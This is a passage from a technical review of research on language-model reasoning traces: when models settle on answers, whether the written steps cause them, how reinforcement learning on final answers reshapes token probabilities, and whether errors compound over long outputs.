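Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) state nearly the opposite conclusion in their title, *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*. They forced models to answer before the reasoning began and after every sentence of it. Averaged over four kinds of task, Qwen3-4B's forced answer changed in only 32% of queries. When it changed, the model wrote about 760 more tokens after the last change.

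The forced answers often switched for a sentence or two and then switched back. Datta and colleagues therefore also calculated a smoothed version, which accepts a new answer only after it has lasted for several sentences in a row. The results for Qwen3-4B varied enormously between tasks:

| Task | Answer changed | Answer changed, smoothed | Tokens after last change, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 2.3% | 1.2% | 856 |
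| Multiple-choice questions | 41.4% | 33.0% | 867 |
| Writing a search query | 46.5% | 37.0% | 107 |
| Math with a numeric answer | 80.6% | 76.5% | 1,193 |

The average of 32% therefore depends heavily on the choice of tasks. It also seems to depend on the smoothing. Without it, the average is 37% if every question counts equally and 43% if every task does. Smoothing hides some late changes, because an answer that first appears in the last sentence never lasts long enough to count. Another weakness is that the average of 760 tokens appears to include only queries on which the answer changed. For choosing a tool, that is about 12 queries out of 1,000.

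Some answers also stay the same by chance. Suppose a model can't answer a four-option question without reasoning, so it guesses C and keeps giving C until its reasoning reaches a different option. On about a quarter of such questions, the reasoning also reaches C, so the answer never changes and appears to have been settled before the reasoning began.

When Qwen3-4B answered without reasoning, its accuracy fell by 15 percentage points on the multiple-choice questions and by 60 points on the math problems. The model evidently had not decided most of its correct math answers at the start. But much of the later text was unnecessary. Datta and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether an answer forced partway through the trace would match the final one, and stopped the trace when the predicted probability of a match was high enough. On math, this saved 836 tokens per problem and lowered accuracy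 by 2.6 points. Stopping at random points saved 952 tokens but lowered accuracy by 22 points.

### How much task difficulty explains

The two studies agree more than their titles suggest. In both, a model can often answer early if the question needs little computation, such as choosing a tool or recalling a common fact, but usually answers later if the question needs a chain of operations. Tool choice is close to one extreme and parity to the other, and an average over tasks mostly depends on how many of each kind the researchers included.

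However, low accuracy doesn't reliably mean that a model settles on its answer late. When Datta and colleagues tested harder benchmarks, the forced answer changed on 73% of the problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, and only 16% of the reasoning tokens came after the last change. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the model got just 5.2% right, but its forced answer changed on only 61% of questions, and half of the tokens came after the last change. A model can settle early because the question is easy or because its reasoning never leads it to a better answer than its first guess.

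On math problems, the long stretch of text after the forced answer last changes needs another explanation. After smoothing, it made up about half of Qwen3-4B's reasoning, whereas the parity probes found the answer only one step before the end. Some of this text probably checks a result the model has already reached. A successful check leaves the forced answer unchanged, but it does more than explain the result because it could have exposed a mistake.

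The methods also account for part of the difference. Forced completion lets the network do the remaining computation in its layers. A model that can count two digits internally could give the right forced answer two digits before the end. A probe at that point would find nothing, because nothing has yet required the model to count ahead.

### When one answer overtakes another

Forced answers also don't show how likely the model was to reach a different final answer. Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues tracked the prefix answer distribution by sampling 16 continuations after every 16 tokens of a reasoning trace. They tested 16 open models with 1.5 to 34 billion parameters on three math benchmarks and one science benchmark.

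In their opening example, 12 is the most likely answer at first, but 18 later overtakes it. The final answer alone doesn't reveal such a switch. Measures of uncertainty can miss it too, because if two answers have probabilities of 90% and 10%, swapping them leaves the uncertainty unchanged. When they compared traces from different models on the same question, they found pairs with nearly the same uncertainty throughout but different leading answers.

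They sort the traces by what happens to the correct answer. In a "rescue", it starts behind and finishes in the lead. In a "detour", it leads at first, falls behind and recovers. In an "escape", it leads at first but not at the end. Some models with similar accuracy had quite different mixtures of these patterns. A few of the switches may be noise, because 16 continuations give only a rough estimate of an answer's probability. If the true probability is 50%, the estimate is typically off by about 12 percentage points, enough to reverse the order of two nearly tied answers.

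Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues connect escapes with overthinking, where further reasoning leads a model away from the right answer. But escapes can also occur when the model reasons for an appropriate length. In the earlier puzzle, most traces in which the model writes B = 0 are escapes if 12 is correct, but the initial probability of 0.69 already accounted for them.

In this study, an answer counts as settled once its probability reaches 80% and never drops below that again. The settling point varied far more between individual traces than between benchmarks. Its standard deviation was 32% of the trace's length among traces by the same model on the same benchmark, 16% between models and 7% between benchmarks. Knowing that a question comes from a set of math problems therefore does little to predict when a given trace will settle. But questions within a benchmark differ in difficulty, which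 may explain much of the variation between traces.

The answer tended to settle earlier than average in the most accurate combinations of model and benchmark. It also settled earlier in models trained to follow instructions than in their base versions, and later when sampling at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. As in the counting example, a reliable model's prefix distribution favours the right answer from the start, so these results don't mean that the more accurate models computed the answer sooner.

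### Whether the written steps cause the answer

An answer that settles late could still come from internal computation alongside the text. To find out whether a model uses its written steps, researchers change them and see what happens to the answer. Truncation tests cut the trace short. Forced answer completion grew out of this work, and Datta and colleagues credit a 2023 study by Lanham and colleagues as their inspiration. Corruption tests replace part of the trace with something false. 2024 studies by Paul and colleagues and by Bentham and colleagues used these tests and concluded that answers did not depend strongly enough on the traces.

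An unchanged answer is hard to interpret in these tests because a model can respond to a corrupted step and still reach the same answer. When Nadgir and colleagues inserted a random operation, the model they studied undid it and still solved the equation. A corruption test that measured only changes in the answer would have shown no effect.

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, tested nine models on problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". The models wrote out B = 5 and then A = 6. The researchers used probes to read the values of A and B from every layer at every token. Before Qwen2.5-7B began writing its reasoning, the best probe was right about B 50.5% of the time and about A 17.9% of the time. Both values became almost perfectly readable during the reasoning, usually a few tokens before the model wrote them. The other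 eight models showed the same pattern.

Kudo and colleagues then copied internal states from a run on one problem into a run on another and checked whether the answer changed to match the first problem. It often did when the states came from the written steps, but states from the problem statement had little effect. A copied state mattered only if it came from the equation the model was currently writing or from the last equation that contained the necessary information. For the 5 in "A = 1 + 5", for example, that earlier equation was the "B = 5" just before it.

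The researchers kept the text of the trace fixed during these tests, so the problem statement could affect the answer only directly, not by changing the steps the model wrote. At least on these problems, the result rules out a hidden answer that bypasses the written steps. Internal states formed while reading the problem could still influence which steps the model writes.

An earlier version of the study, *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024), reported that models solve one-step parts of a problem before the trace begins and leave only the longer calculations for the trace. On the same kind of problem, its probes found B in Qwen2.5-7B before the trace with 99.7% accuracy, compared with 50.5% in the 2026 paper.

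The drop most likely happened because the 2026 version changed the test problems so that they share no expressions with the training problems. A probe trained on "2 + 3" with the answer 5 can learn that sum itself, even if the model's internal state encodes only the two numbers. For a new expression, the probe has to find the result in that state. An accuracy of 50.5% for a one-digit number is still well above chance, so the model may have done part of the calculation in advance.

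In the preprint, Kudo and colleagues also ran the most direct test of a conflict between internal states and text. They replaced the states at the end of "B = 2 + 4" with states from a problem containing "B = 2 + 3". When the model then wrote its own trace, its final answer always matched the inserted states. When the researchers instead made it continue from the original trace, the answer matched that trace in all 2,000 cases. The states from the problem statement therefore influenced the answer only through the steps the model wrote.

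They originally took the effect of the replacement as evidence that the model had computed B in advance. But the two problems differ in the last number of that equation, and the replaced states include those at that number's position. The replacement may have done little more than change the 4 to a 3, which the model then copied into its trace before doing the addition there.

Chen and colleagues found similar evidence on questions that need less calculation. When they swapped traces, the trace almost entirely determined a model's top choice. But finished traces often state their conclusions, so such swaps partly test whether a stated conclusion determines the model's answer.

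In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) cut a model's solutions to word problems at ten points and had three small models guess its answer from the partial text, without seeing the question. In one example, Sarah buys notebooks for $12 and pens for $4, and the guessing models have a good chance of finding the answer, 16, once they have seen more than about 60% of the text. Tests like this measure how much of the answer the text contains. If another model can already work out the answer from the text, a probe that finds it at the same point is no evidence of a hidden plan.

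### Raising direct accuracy by rotating one state

One recent result suggests that models can answer accurately without most of the reasoning trace. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, changed a single internal state before the model began its reply. When Llama 3.1 8B was prompted to answer immediately, this change raised its average accuracy across 25 tasks from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Qwen 2.5 7B went from 52% to 86%, compared with 77% with reasoning. After the change, both models averaged 19 tokens per question, about a tenth the length of their usual traces.

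The method works on one question at a time:

1. The model writes a reasoning trace for the question, and the researchers save its internal state at every token.
2. They run the prompt for an immediate answer again and again, each time replacing its last internal state with one of the saved ones.
3. They sort the saved states by whether the model then gave the correct answer. For Llama, 17% of them led to a correct answer.
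4. They average each group and subtract half of the "incorrect" average from the "correct" one, which gives a direction.
5. They rotate the last state of the original prompt to point in this direction, without changing its length.

The third step uses the answer key, so the direction contains information that the model didn't have. Suppose a model has no information about the answer to a yes-or-no question. Half of its saved states happen to make it output "yes" and the other half "no". If the correct answer is "yes", sorting by correctness puts all the "yes" states in one group. A direction built from this group will make the model output "yes". Repeating this procedure over many questions could make the model almost always right without any of its states containing an answer.

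Most of the 25 tasks have a small set of possible answers, so this could explain much of the gain. It also fits the results of the controls. Rotating the state towards the average of the "incorrect" group lowered Llama's accuracy to 9%, far worse than guessing on most of these tasks. When Mehrafarin and Konstas averaged the directions of all the questions in a task, accuracy stayed at 46%. Averaging over questions with different answers would cancel out any push towards a particular one.

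It can't explain the whole result, because some tasks require a calculation. On the GSM8K word problems, Llama got 9% right when prompted for an immediate answer, and after the rotation it did about as well as with normal reasoning. But it then wrote an average of 39 tokens, including steps such as "$21 + $50 = $71", although the prompt had told it not to show any. On these tasks, the rotation seems to have switched on a short form of step-by-step reasoning. This is good evidence that a model can manage with far fewer than the 179 tokens it normally writes, but it still worked out the answer in writing.

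Mehrafarin and Konstas propose training a model to predict the direction from the question alone, so that no trace or answer key is needed. In their first attempt, accuracy was the same as with the unmodified prompt. If a later attempt succeeds on new questions, that would be much stronger evidence that the model could have found the answer without the long trace.

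## How training on final answers changes the next token

After pretraining, reasoning models are trained further by having them write complete solutions to problems with checkable answers. A program compares each final answer with the correct one. Training then makes the tokens of successful solutions more likely, so the next-token probabilities are no longer forecasts of existing text.

In GRPO, a common algorithm for training on final answers, the model writes several traces for the same question. Each trace gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its score is the reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two traces out of eight are correct, those two score +1.73 and the others −0.58. Every token in a trace gets the same score, including any mistakes that the trace later corrects. If all eight traces fail, they all score zero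 and the model learns nothing from the question. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that under mild assumptions GRPO makes correct answers more likely than under the original model.

### From whole traces to single tokens

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard objective, which in this notation is to maximize

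E[r] − b × KL(p_new ‖ p_old)

Here r is the reward, and b sets the weight of the penalty, the KL divergence between the new and old models. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) works out the best possible result for whole texts:

p_new(text) = p_old(text) × exp(r/b) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Traces with wrong answers get a weight of 1, and traces with correct answers get a larger weight, exp(1/b). As the title suggests, the old model acts as a prior and the reward as evidence.

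The probability of a single token follows from this. After a text s, the new probability of token t is the share of the reweighted texts starting with s in which t comes next. Reweighting multiplies the old probability of those texts by the average of exp(r/b) over their continuations. So

p_new(t | s) ∝ p_old(t | s) × E[exp(r/b) | s, t]

where E averages over the ways the old model could continue, and ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, reach the same formula by working backwards from the end of the text. Each token's new probability depends on how well its continuations end.

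Suppose a model can start a word problem by guessing a value or by writing an equation. It guesses with probability 0.8 and then gets the answer right 10% of the time. It writes an equation with probability 0.2 and then gets the answer right 60% of the time. If exp(1/b) = 20, the average weight after a guess is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9:

| First step | Old probability | Success rate | Average weight | Product | New probability |
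|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a value | 0.8 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 2.32 | 0.48 |
| Write an equation | 0.2 | 0.6 | 12.4 | 2.48 | 0.52 |

The same reweighting applies to every later token. Overall accuracy rises from 20% to 83%, but it would reach only 36% if the first step alone changed. As the penalty shrinks toward zero, the probability of starting with an equation approaches 0.12/0.20 = 0.6, the fraction of the old model's correct solutions that started that way.

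The objective reading doesn't apply to this stage because the 0.48 doesn't estimate how often anything occurs in the pretraining text. It depends on complete traces and an answer key, whereas the 0.8 was an estimate of how often solutions like this begin with a guess.

The content reading still applies after training on final answers, but the model's rule for choosing the next step now favours steps that tend to lead to correct answers over steps that people tend to write. The reward depends only on the final answer, so a correct answer gets the same reward whether the steps before it are careful, irrelevant or missing. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes that rewarding final answers is not enough to ensure that another model can infer the answer from the reasoning, or that the model's own answer depends on that reasoning.

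This does not show that the network computes the answer in advance. The success rate of 0.6 is an average over many possible continuations, and training finds it by trial and error. Solutions that start with an equation get more rewards, so training makes that opening more likely. To choose it, the network only has to recognise the kind of problem on which equations work, which it can do before solving the problem.

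A real network can only approximate the average over continuations. According to *From zero-shot decoding to grand-canonical reasoning*, written steps help because the network makes a new estimate after each one.

Real training can also fall short of the formula. In the path-star task, next-token training left networks guessing which arm leads to the target. Only the right arm earns the reward, so with a small b the formula gives it almost all the probability. Yet when Zhou and colleagues applied REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, accuracy on new graphs stayed no better than guessing. Their own method leaves the model unchanged and trains a separate network to estimate how well each candidate token will turn out. Guided by these estimates, the model chose the right arm almost every time. The rewards evidently contained enough information, but the usual algorithms didn't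 train the original network to use it. Zhou and colleagues suspect this is because a shortcut is hard to unlearn.

### How rare solutions take over

Worked solutions can be rare in the training text and still dominate a model's output after reinforcement learning. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2026) shows this with the parity task, in which the model must determine whether a list of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. A share p of the training examples gives the running parity after every bit, and the rest give only the final answer.

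Small transformers trained from scratch on lists of 50 bits quickly learned the long form but made no progress on the short one. They wrote a correct long solution with probability p and otherwise guessed, so their accuracy was p + (1 − p)/2, or 62.5% for p = 0.25. But if p was below about 1/3, accuracy dropped to 50% when they always took the most probable token.

The reason lies in the second token. The running parity after one bit is that bit, so every long solution starts by copying it. Half of the short guesses happen to start with the same token. After that token, the probability that the solution continues is

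p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p/(1 + p)

which is above one half only if p is above 1/3. Below that, the most probable next token ends the text, and the model's whole answer is a copy of the first bit.

Reinforcement learning changes the proportions of long solutions and short guesses. In the simplest version, the model generates answers, discards the wrong ones and trains on the rest. This keeps all of the long solutions but only half of the short guesses. Each round therefore raises the share of long solutions from p to 2p/(1 + p), which doubles their odds. Starting from 5%, the share rises to 9.5%, 17.4%, 29.6% and 45.7%, so the model switches to long solutions after four rounds. This is the reweighting formula with a tiny penalty, applied repeatedly with the latest model as the old one.

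With p = 0.25, the model's most probable answers were still no better than guesses after next-token training on more than ten million sequences. Once training switched to reinforcement learning, accuracy soon reached 100%, and the typical output grew from 1 token to 50. Switching too early could make the outputs longer without making them correct, presumably because the model had not yet learned the long form well enough.

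Traces grew because long ones were right more often; the reward did not depend on length. The long form helped because it was much easier to learn, not because the model had too few layers, since even a shallow transformer can represent the parity of any number of bits. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that a simplified model trained in both stages learns parity efficiently unless long solutions are exponentially rare.

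Tsilivis and colleagues found the same pattern when small transformers multiplied five-digit numbers. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K word problems, with the working included in only 5% of the examples. Reinforcement learning quickly made the model as accurate as one trained on all the working. The model then kept improving, while its traces grew longer and stopped resembling the fine-tuning examples. They suggest that training first recovered the rare worked solutions and then drew on material from pretraining.

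### Where the changes occur

According to the formula, a token's probability stays the same if its continuations succeed as often as the average continuation at that point. Many positions also have only one plausible token. Large changes should therefore occur at few positions.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 120 AIME competition problems. Reinforcement learning had raised Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. They had the original model write the solutions, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different tokens. The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens, which recovered 90.5% of the gain. Each of these tokens also influenced what the original model wrote next, and its responses became nearly twice as long.

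The trained model usually opens with "Alright, I have this problem". Forcing the original model to start with "Alright" alone raised its accuracy to 13.2%, an increase equal to 35% of the gain from training. That word contains no information about the answer, so changing a token can improve accuracy without the model computing the answer in advance.

Most of the gain came from later tokens, and simple rules couldn't reproduce it. The trained model often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but when Zhang and colleagues forced the original model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of positions, accuracy fell to 4.5%. It is hard to tell which inserted tokens mattered. In a sample of successful solutions, three quarters of the inserted tokens were ordinary changes of wording.

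### Selecting abilities or adding them

Researchers disagree about whether training on final answers adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. They usually measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the main case for selection. In tests on mathematics, code and questions about images, trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of math problems, a 32B original model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the original model's solutions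 to the 25 hardest GSM8K questions it had solved and found at least one valid solution for 24. The trained models' traces were also fairly probable under the original models. Training on traces from a stronger model, by contrast, did extend what a model could solve.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar convergence on AIME:

| Attempts per problem | Original model | Trained model | Original with inserted tokens |
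|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The last column complicates the argument for selection because the original model, helped by the trained model's choices, solved more problems than the trained model did. The trained model's own pass@256 therefore understates how useful those choices are. Zhang and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove that training created new solutions. The inserted-token method also runs both models at every token, so each attempt takes more compute.

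Training can reduce pass@k, the share of problems solved within k attempts, by making the model worse at some problems. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises one rate to 90% and lowers the other to zero. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 5% to 45%, but the share solved within 256 attempts falls from almost 100% to 50%.

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) present evidence for selection from a controlled experiment. They replaced ordinary numbers with arbitrary symbols and taught a 1.5B model to solve arithmetic problems with them. Some problems gave a starting value and a list of operations, which suits working forwards. Others gave the result and asked for the starting value, which suits working backwards. They trained one version of the model on only the forward method, another on only the backward method,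 and a third on both, with the method for each problem chosen at random.

All three versions got about 80% right before reinforcement learning. After training on longer problems, the forward-only version levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only version at about 50%. The version that had seen both methods exceeded 95%, mainly because it learned which method suited each problem. It also made fewer errors within each method, but none of the versions showed a new method.

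For factual recall, *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) also points to selection. Trained models had a clear advantage with up to 64 attempts, but it had narrowed by 256. Training seems to have made it easier for the models to retrieve facts they already stored.

The argument that training gives models new abilities depends largely on how they combine steps. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) note that a model that gets each of five independent steps right 30% of the time solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024. If training raises the single-step rate to 70%, that probability rises to 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. They trained models only on single operations in unfamiliar algebraic systems and tested them on two to five operations. Accuracy on the longer problems closely followed the product of the single-step accuracies, with correlations of 0.69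 to 0.96. Since the models had practised only single steps, this is good evidence for the content reading.

Whether solving the longer problems counts as a new ability depends on the number of attempts. Wang and colleagues treat a success rate of 0.0024 as effectively zero, but it gives a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts and 91% in 1,000. Still, the probability of success rises about 69-fold in this example, because practice on single steps carries over to every problem that uses them. The reweighting formula misses this effect when applied to one question at a time, since with exp(1/b) = 20 no trace can become more than 20 times as likely.

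That transfer has limits. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on two separate math skills often scored above 69% on each, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that needed both. Accuracy on problems that required a new strategy stayed near zero in most settings. Repeating similar operations is probably easier than working out how two different skills fit together.

Training on combined problems seems to work better than training on separate ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins two problems so that the answer to one becomes an input to the other. A 4B model trained on these pairs reached 69.4% accuracy on chains of three problems, compared with 40.3% when trained on the original problems. For a 30B model, the figures were 78.4% and 58.5%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks transfers to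 the individual skills, but that training on those skills alone may not be enough for combined tasks.

*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied Countdown, where a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. The trained models generalized to larger sets of numbers and to expressions with structures that were not in the training data. They learned balanced expressions like (a + b) × (c − d) first and remained unreliable on expressions like a − (b − (c − d)).

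The effect also depends on the training method. Yue and colleagues suggested that training over several turns of interaction might extend abilities where single-answer training had not. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), trained models stayed ahead of the original ones as the number of attempts grew, across several algorithms and model families. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that choosing problems according to the model's current limits often improved results with both few and many attempts.

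In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), giving a model partial credit for near misses raised the rate at which it produced a target string from about 0.5% to nearly 50%, while an all-or-nothing reward failed. The original model would already have had about a 72% chance of producing the string at least once in 256 attempts, so partial credit made an existing but rare behaviour learnable.

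Selection explains most of the gains in the single-answer math experiments, but the composition and multi-turn results show that training can do more when the tasks require it. These studies mostly used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and several training runs lasted a thousand steps or fewer, so they don't establish a limit on what much longer training can add.

### Reasoning before each predicted token

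Rewarding whole traces can also train a model on its original task of predicting existing text. In Reinforcement Pre-Training (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the model reads part of a text, writes a reasoning trace about what could come next, and then predicts it. The reward is 1 if the prediction exactly matches the text that follows and ends where a token of that text ends, and 0 otherwise.

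They started from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model that could already reason, and used 4,428 competition math problems with their solutions. A smaller model helped them skip tokens that were easy to predict. For each remaining position, the 14B model wrote eight traces, and GRPO trained it on the rewards with no penalty for leaving the original model. These are the shares of tokens it predicted correctly on held-out text:

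| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, immediate prediction | 41.6% | 29.5% | 20.4% |
| Original model, reasoning first | 3.3% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Trained model, reasoning first | 45.1% | 33.6% | 23.8% |

The very low scores in the middle row suggest that the original model had trouble with the unusual task itself, so immediate prediction is the fairer comparison. The trained model scored three to four points higher than that, but it had to generate a whole reasoning trace for every token it predicted. With this improvement, the 14B model matched a 32B model that predicted immediately.

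The training also helped with ordinary questions. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, accuracy with reasoning rose from 68.9% to 71.1%. On 200 problems with checkable answers, it rose from 51.2% to 56.3%, and further reinforcement learning raised it to 58.3%. When the model was instead given more ordinary next-token training on the same texts, accuracy fell to 10.7%. Much of that drop may come from damage to the model's way of reasoning, because the texts contained finished solutions without the long reasoning traces it had learned to write.

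An exact-match reward trains a model toward different probabilities than the pretraining loss does. If "steps" follows a phrase 60% of the time and "examples" 40%, the pretraining loss is lowest when the model assigns them those probabilities, while the exact-match reward is highest when the model always predicts "steps". Training on the exact-match reward therefore doesn't push the model's probabilities to match the frequencies in the text, even though the target is still the next token of an existing text.

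*BOW* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a softer reward. One model writes reasoning about the next word without seeing it. A second model, which stays fixed during training, reads only this reasoning and assigns a probability to every possible next word. The reward is the probability it assigns to the actual next word. In the paper's example, the text is "I like fruits a lot, so for lunch, I ate two", and the reasoning describes fairly large fruits. The second model assigns 0.2 each to apples, pears and bananas. The actual next word is "pears", so the reward is 0.2.

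This reward alone would still favour naming the single most likely word. Shen and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty when the second model's probabilities differ from those it would produce if given the original text. The penalty encourages reasoning that allows for several plausible words.

BOW trained the models on about 45,000 words, selected from 178 short murder mysteries because predicting those words seemed to require reasoning. It raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average over ten benchmarks from 69.7% to 70.8% and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's from 67.1% to 67.4%, though some individual scores fell. Ordinary next-word training on selected words lowered the averages to 62.6% and 36.4%. BOW thus avoided this damage but improved the models only slightly.

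## What step-by-step prediction means for long reasoning

Reinforcement learning on final answers often makes traces longer, and a longer trace has more places to go wrong. The computer scientist Yann LeCun (2024), in the Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, argued that this dooms models that produce one token after another. If each token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

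P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.01, the formula gives 0.37 for 100 tokens and 0.00004 for 1,000. On his slide, LeCun calls the problem unfixable without a major redesign. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes another version of the slide, in which he adds that the formula assumes independent errors.

### The premises of the argument

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, finds that the formula assumes every position has the same error rate, errors are independent, and no error can be undone.

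Independence matters less than it seems. For any model, the chain rule gives

P(no error in n steps) = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − eₙ)

where eᵢ is the probability of an error at step i if all the earlier steps were right. If eᵢ never falls below some fixed value, the product shrinks exponentially whether or not the errors are independent. Clustered errors can prevent this. Suppose a model makes no errors on half of its problems and errs on 2% of the steps in the other half. Its average error rate is 1%, but it gets through 100 steps without an error 57% of the time instead of 37%, and through 1,000 steps 50% of the time.

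Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reject the assumption of equal rates. They cite a measurement in which only about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depended strongly on distant context. They call these key tokens and give them a separate error rate:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here k is the number of key tokens, and e_non, the error rate for all other tokens, approaches zero as the context grows. If k is the square root of n, a text of 10,000 tokens has only 100 key tokens. If the error rate for key tokens, e_key, is 0.01 and there are no other errors, the text is correct with probability 0.37. Arbuzov and colleagues call their model a synthesis and have not fitted it to data. Its assumption that k grows more slowly than n also fails for long calculations. For example, tracking the order of five books on a shelf takes twice as many key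 tokens when there are twice as many instructions for rearranging them.

For reasoning traces, the weakest assumption is that errors are permanent. If a model writes 7 × 2 = 15 and corrects it two lines later, the trace can still end in the right answer. When only the final answer matters, e should therefore count only the mistakes that the model never repairs. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) explicitly assumes, in its theory of how quality declines with length, that later tokens never undo an earlier error. That assumption suits a task such as copying a document, where every token is part of the result, but an abandoned step in a reasoning trace only uses extra tokens.

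### A chain with repairs

If a model errs on 1% of its steps, and a check after each step catches and repairs 95% of those errors, the remaining error rate is 0.05% per step. The chance of success still falls exponentially with the number of steps, but the model can take 20 times as many steps before reaching the same chance of failure.

The curve changes shape if the model can also repair an error later. Miranda suggests a process with two states, on track and off track. If the model leaves the track with probability e at each step and returns with probability r, it is on track after n steps with probability

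r/(e + r) + e/(e + r) × (1 − e − r)ⁿ

With e = 0.01 and r = 0.2, an error lasts five steps on average. The second term soon vanishes, and the probability settles at about 0.95:

| Steps | No repair | Immediate check that catches 95% | Later repair possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | Almost 0 | 0.007 | 0.95 |

The last column assumes that every error can be repaired. If one error in a hundred can't be, the model will fail to recover in about 60% of 10,000-step runs. Miranda proposes testing which curve fits models that work with a strict checker, but reports no results.

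### Measurements of long tasks

Early evidence supported LeCun's view. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) found that errors accumulated as GPT-2-era models generated longer text. His slide also cites *Faith and Fate*, a 2023 paper by Dziri and colleagues on the limits of transformers in multi-step tasks such as multiplying long numbers. Models have since become much better at such tasks. In the tests by Baherwani and colleagues, GPT-5.5 multiplied four-digit numbers almost perfectly without writing any steps.

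Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula around. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never repairs an error, the number of steps it can complete with success rate s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a target success rate of s = 0.5, raising the per-step accuracy p from 99% to 99.9% extends the achievable task length H from 69 steps to 693. This improvement barely shows on a test of single steps, but it lets the model complete tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate.

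They then tested whether p stays constant. Their prompt gave a list of words, each with a number. On every turn, the model was given one of the words and had to add its number to a running total. Models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families had to give the new total without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in less than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on, so the assumption of a constant error rate was too optimistic here.

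Part of the decline came from the models' own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier totals in the conversation with a set in which a chosen share were wrong, then checked whether the model updated the latest total correctly. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did on turn 100. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect after an error-free history, but also got worse when it contained errors. The researchers suspect the cause is next-token training, which teaches a model to continue a text the way it has been going.

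Qwen3 models with thinking mode on did not show this effect. Their accuracy on turn 100 was stable even when every earlier total was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to give correct answers rather than likely continuations. Their context also no longer included their reasoning from earlier turns, which may have led them to work out each turn afresh.

In a single turn with reasoning, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 could add up 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. To reach that accuracy without correcting any mistakes, GPT-5 could make only about one mistake per 10,000 steps. This test is easier than a chain in which each step needs the previous result, because numbers can be added in any order. These models are from 2025, and according to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), the length of task that models can complete at a fixed reliability has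 kept growing roughly exponentially.

*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how accuracy declines with length on repetitive tasks. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to a certain length and then fell faster than exponentially. This fits a per-step error rate that rises with length, as in the running totals.

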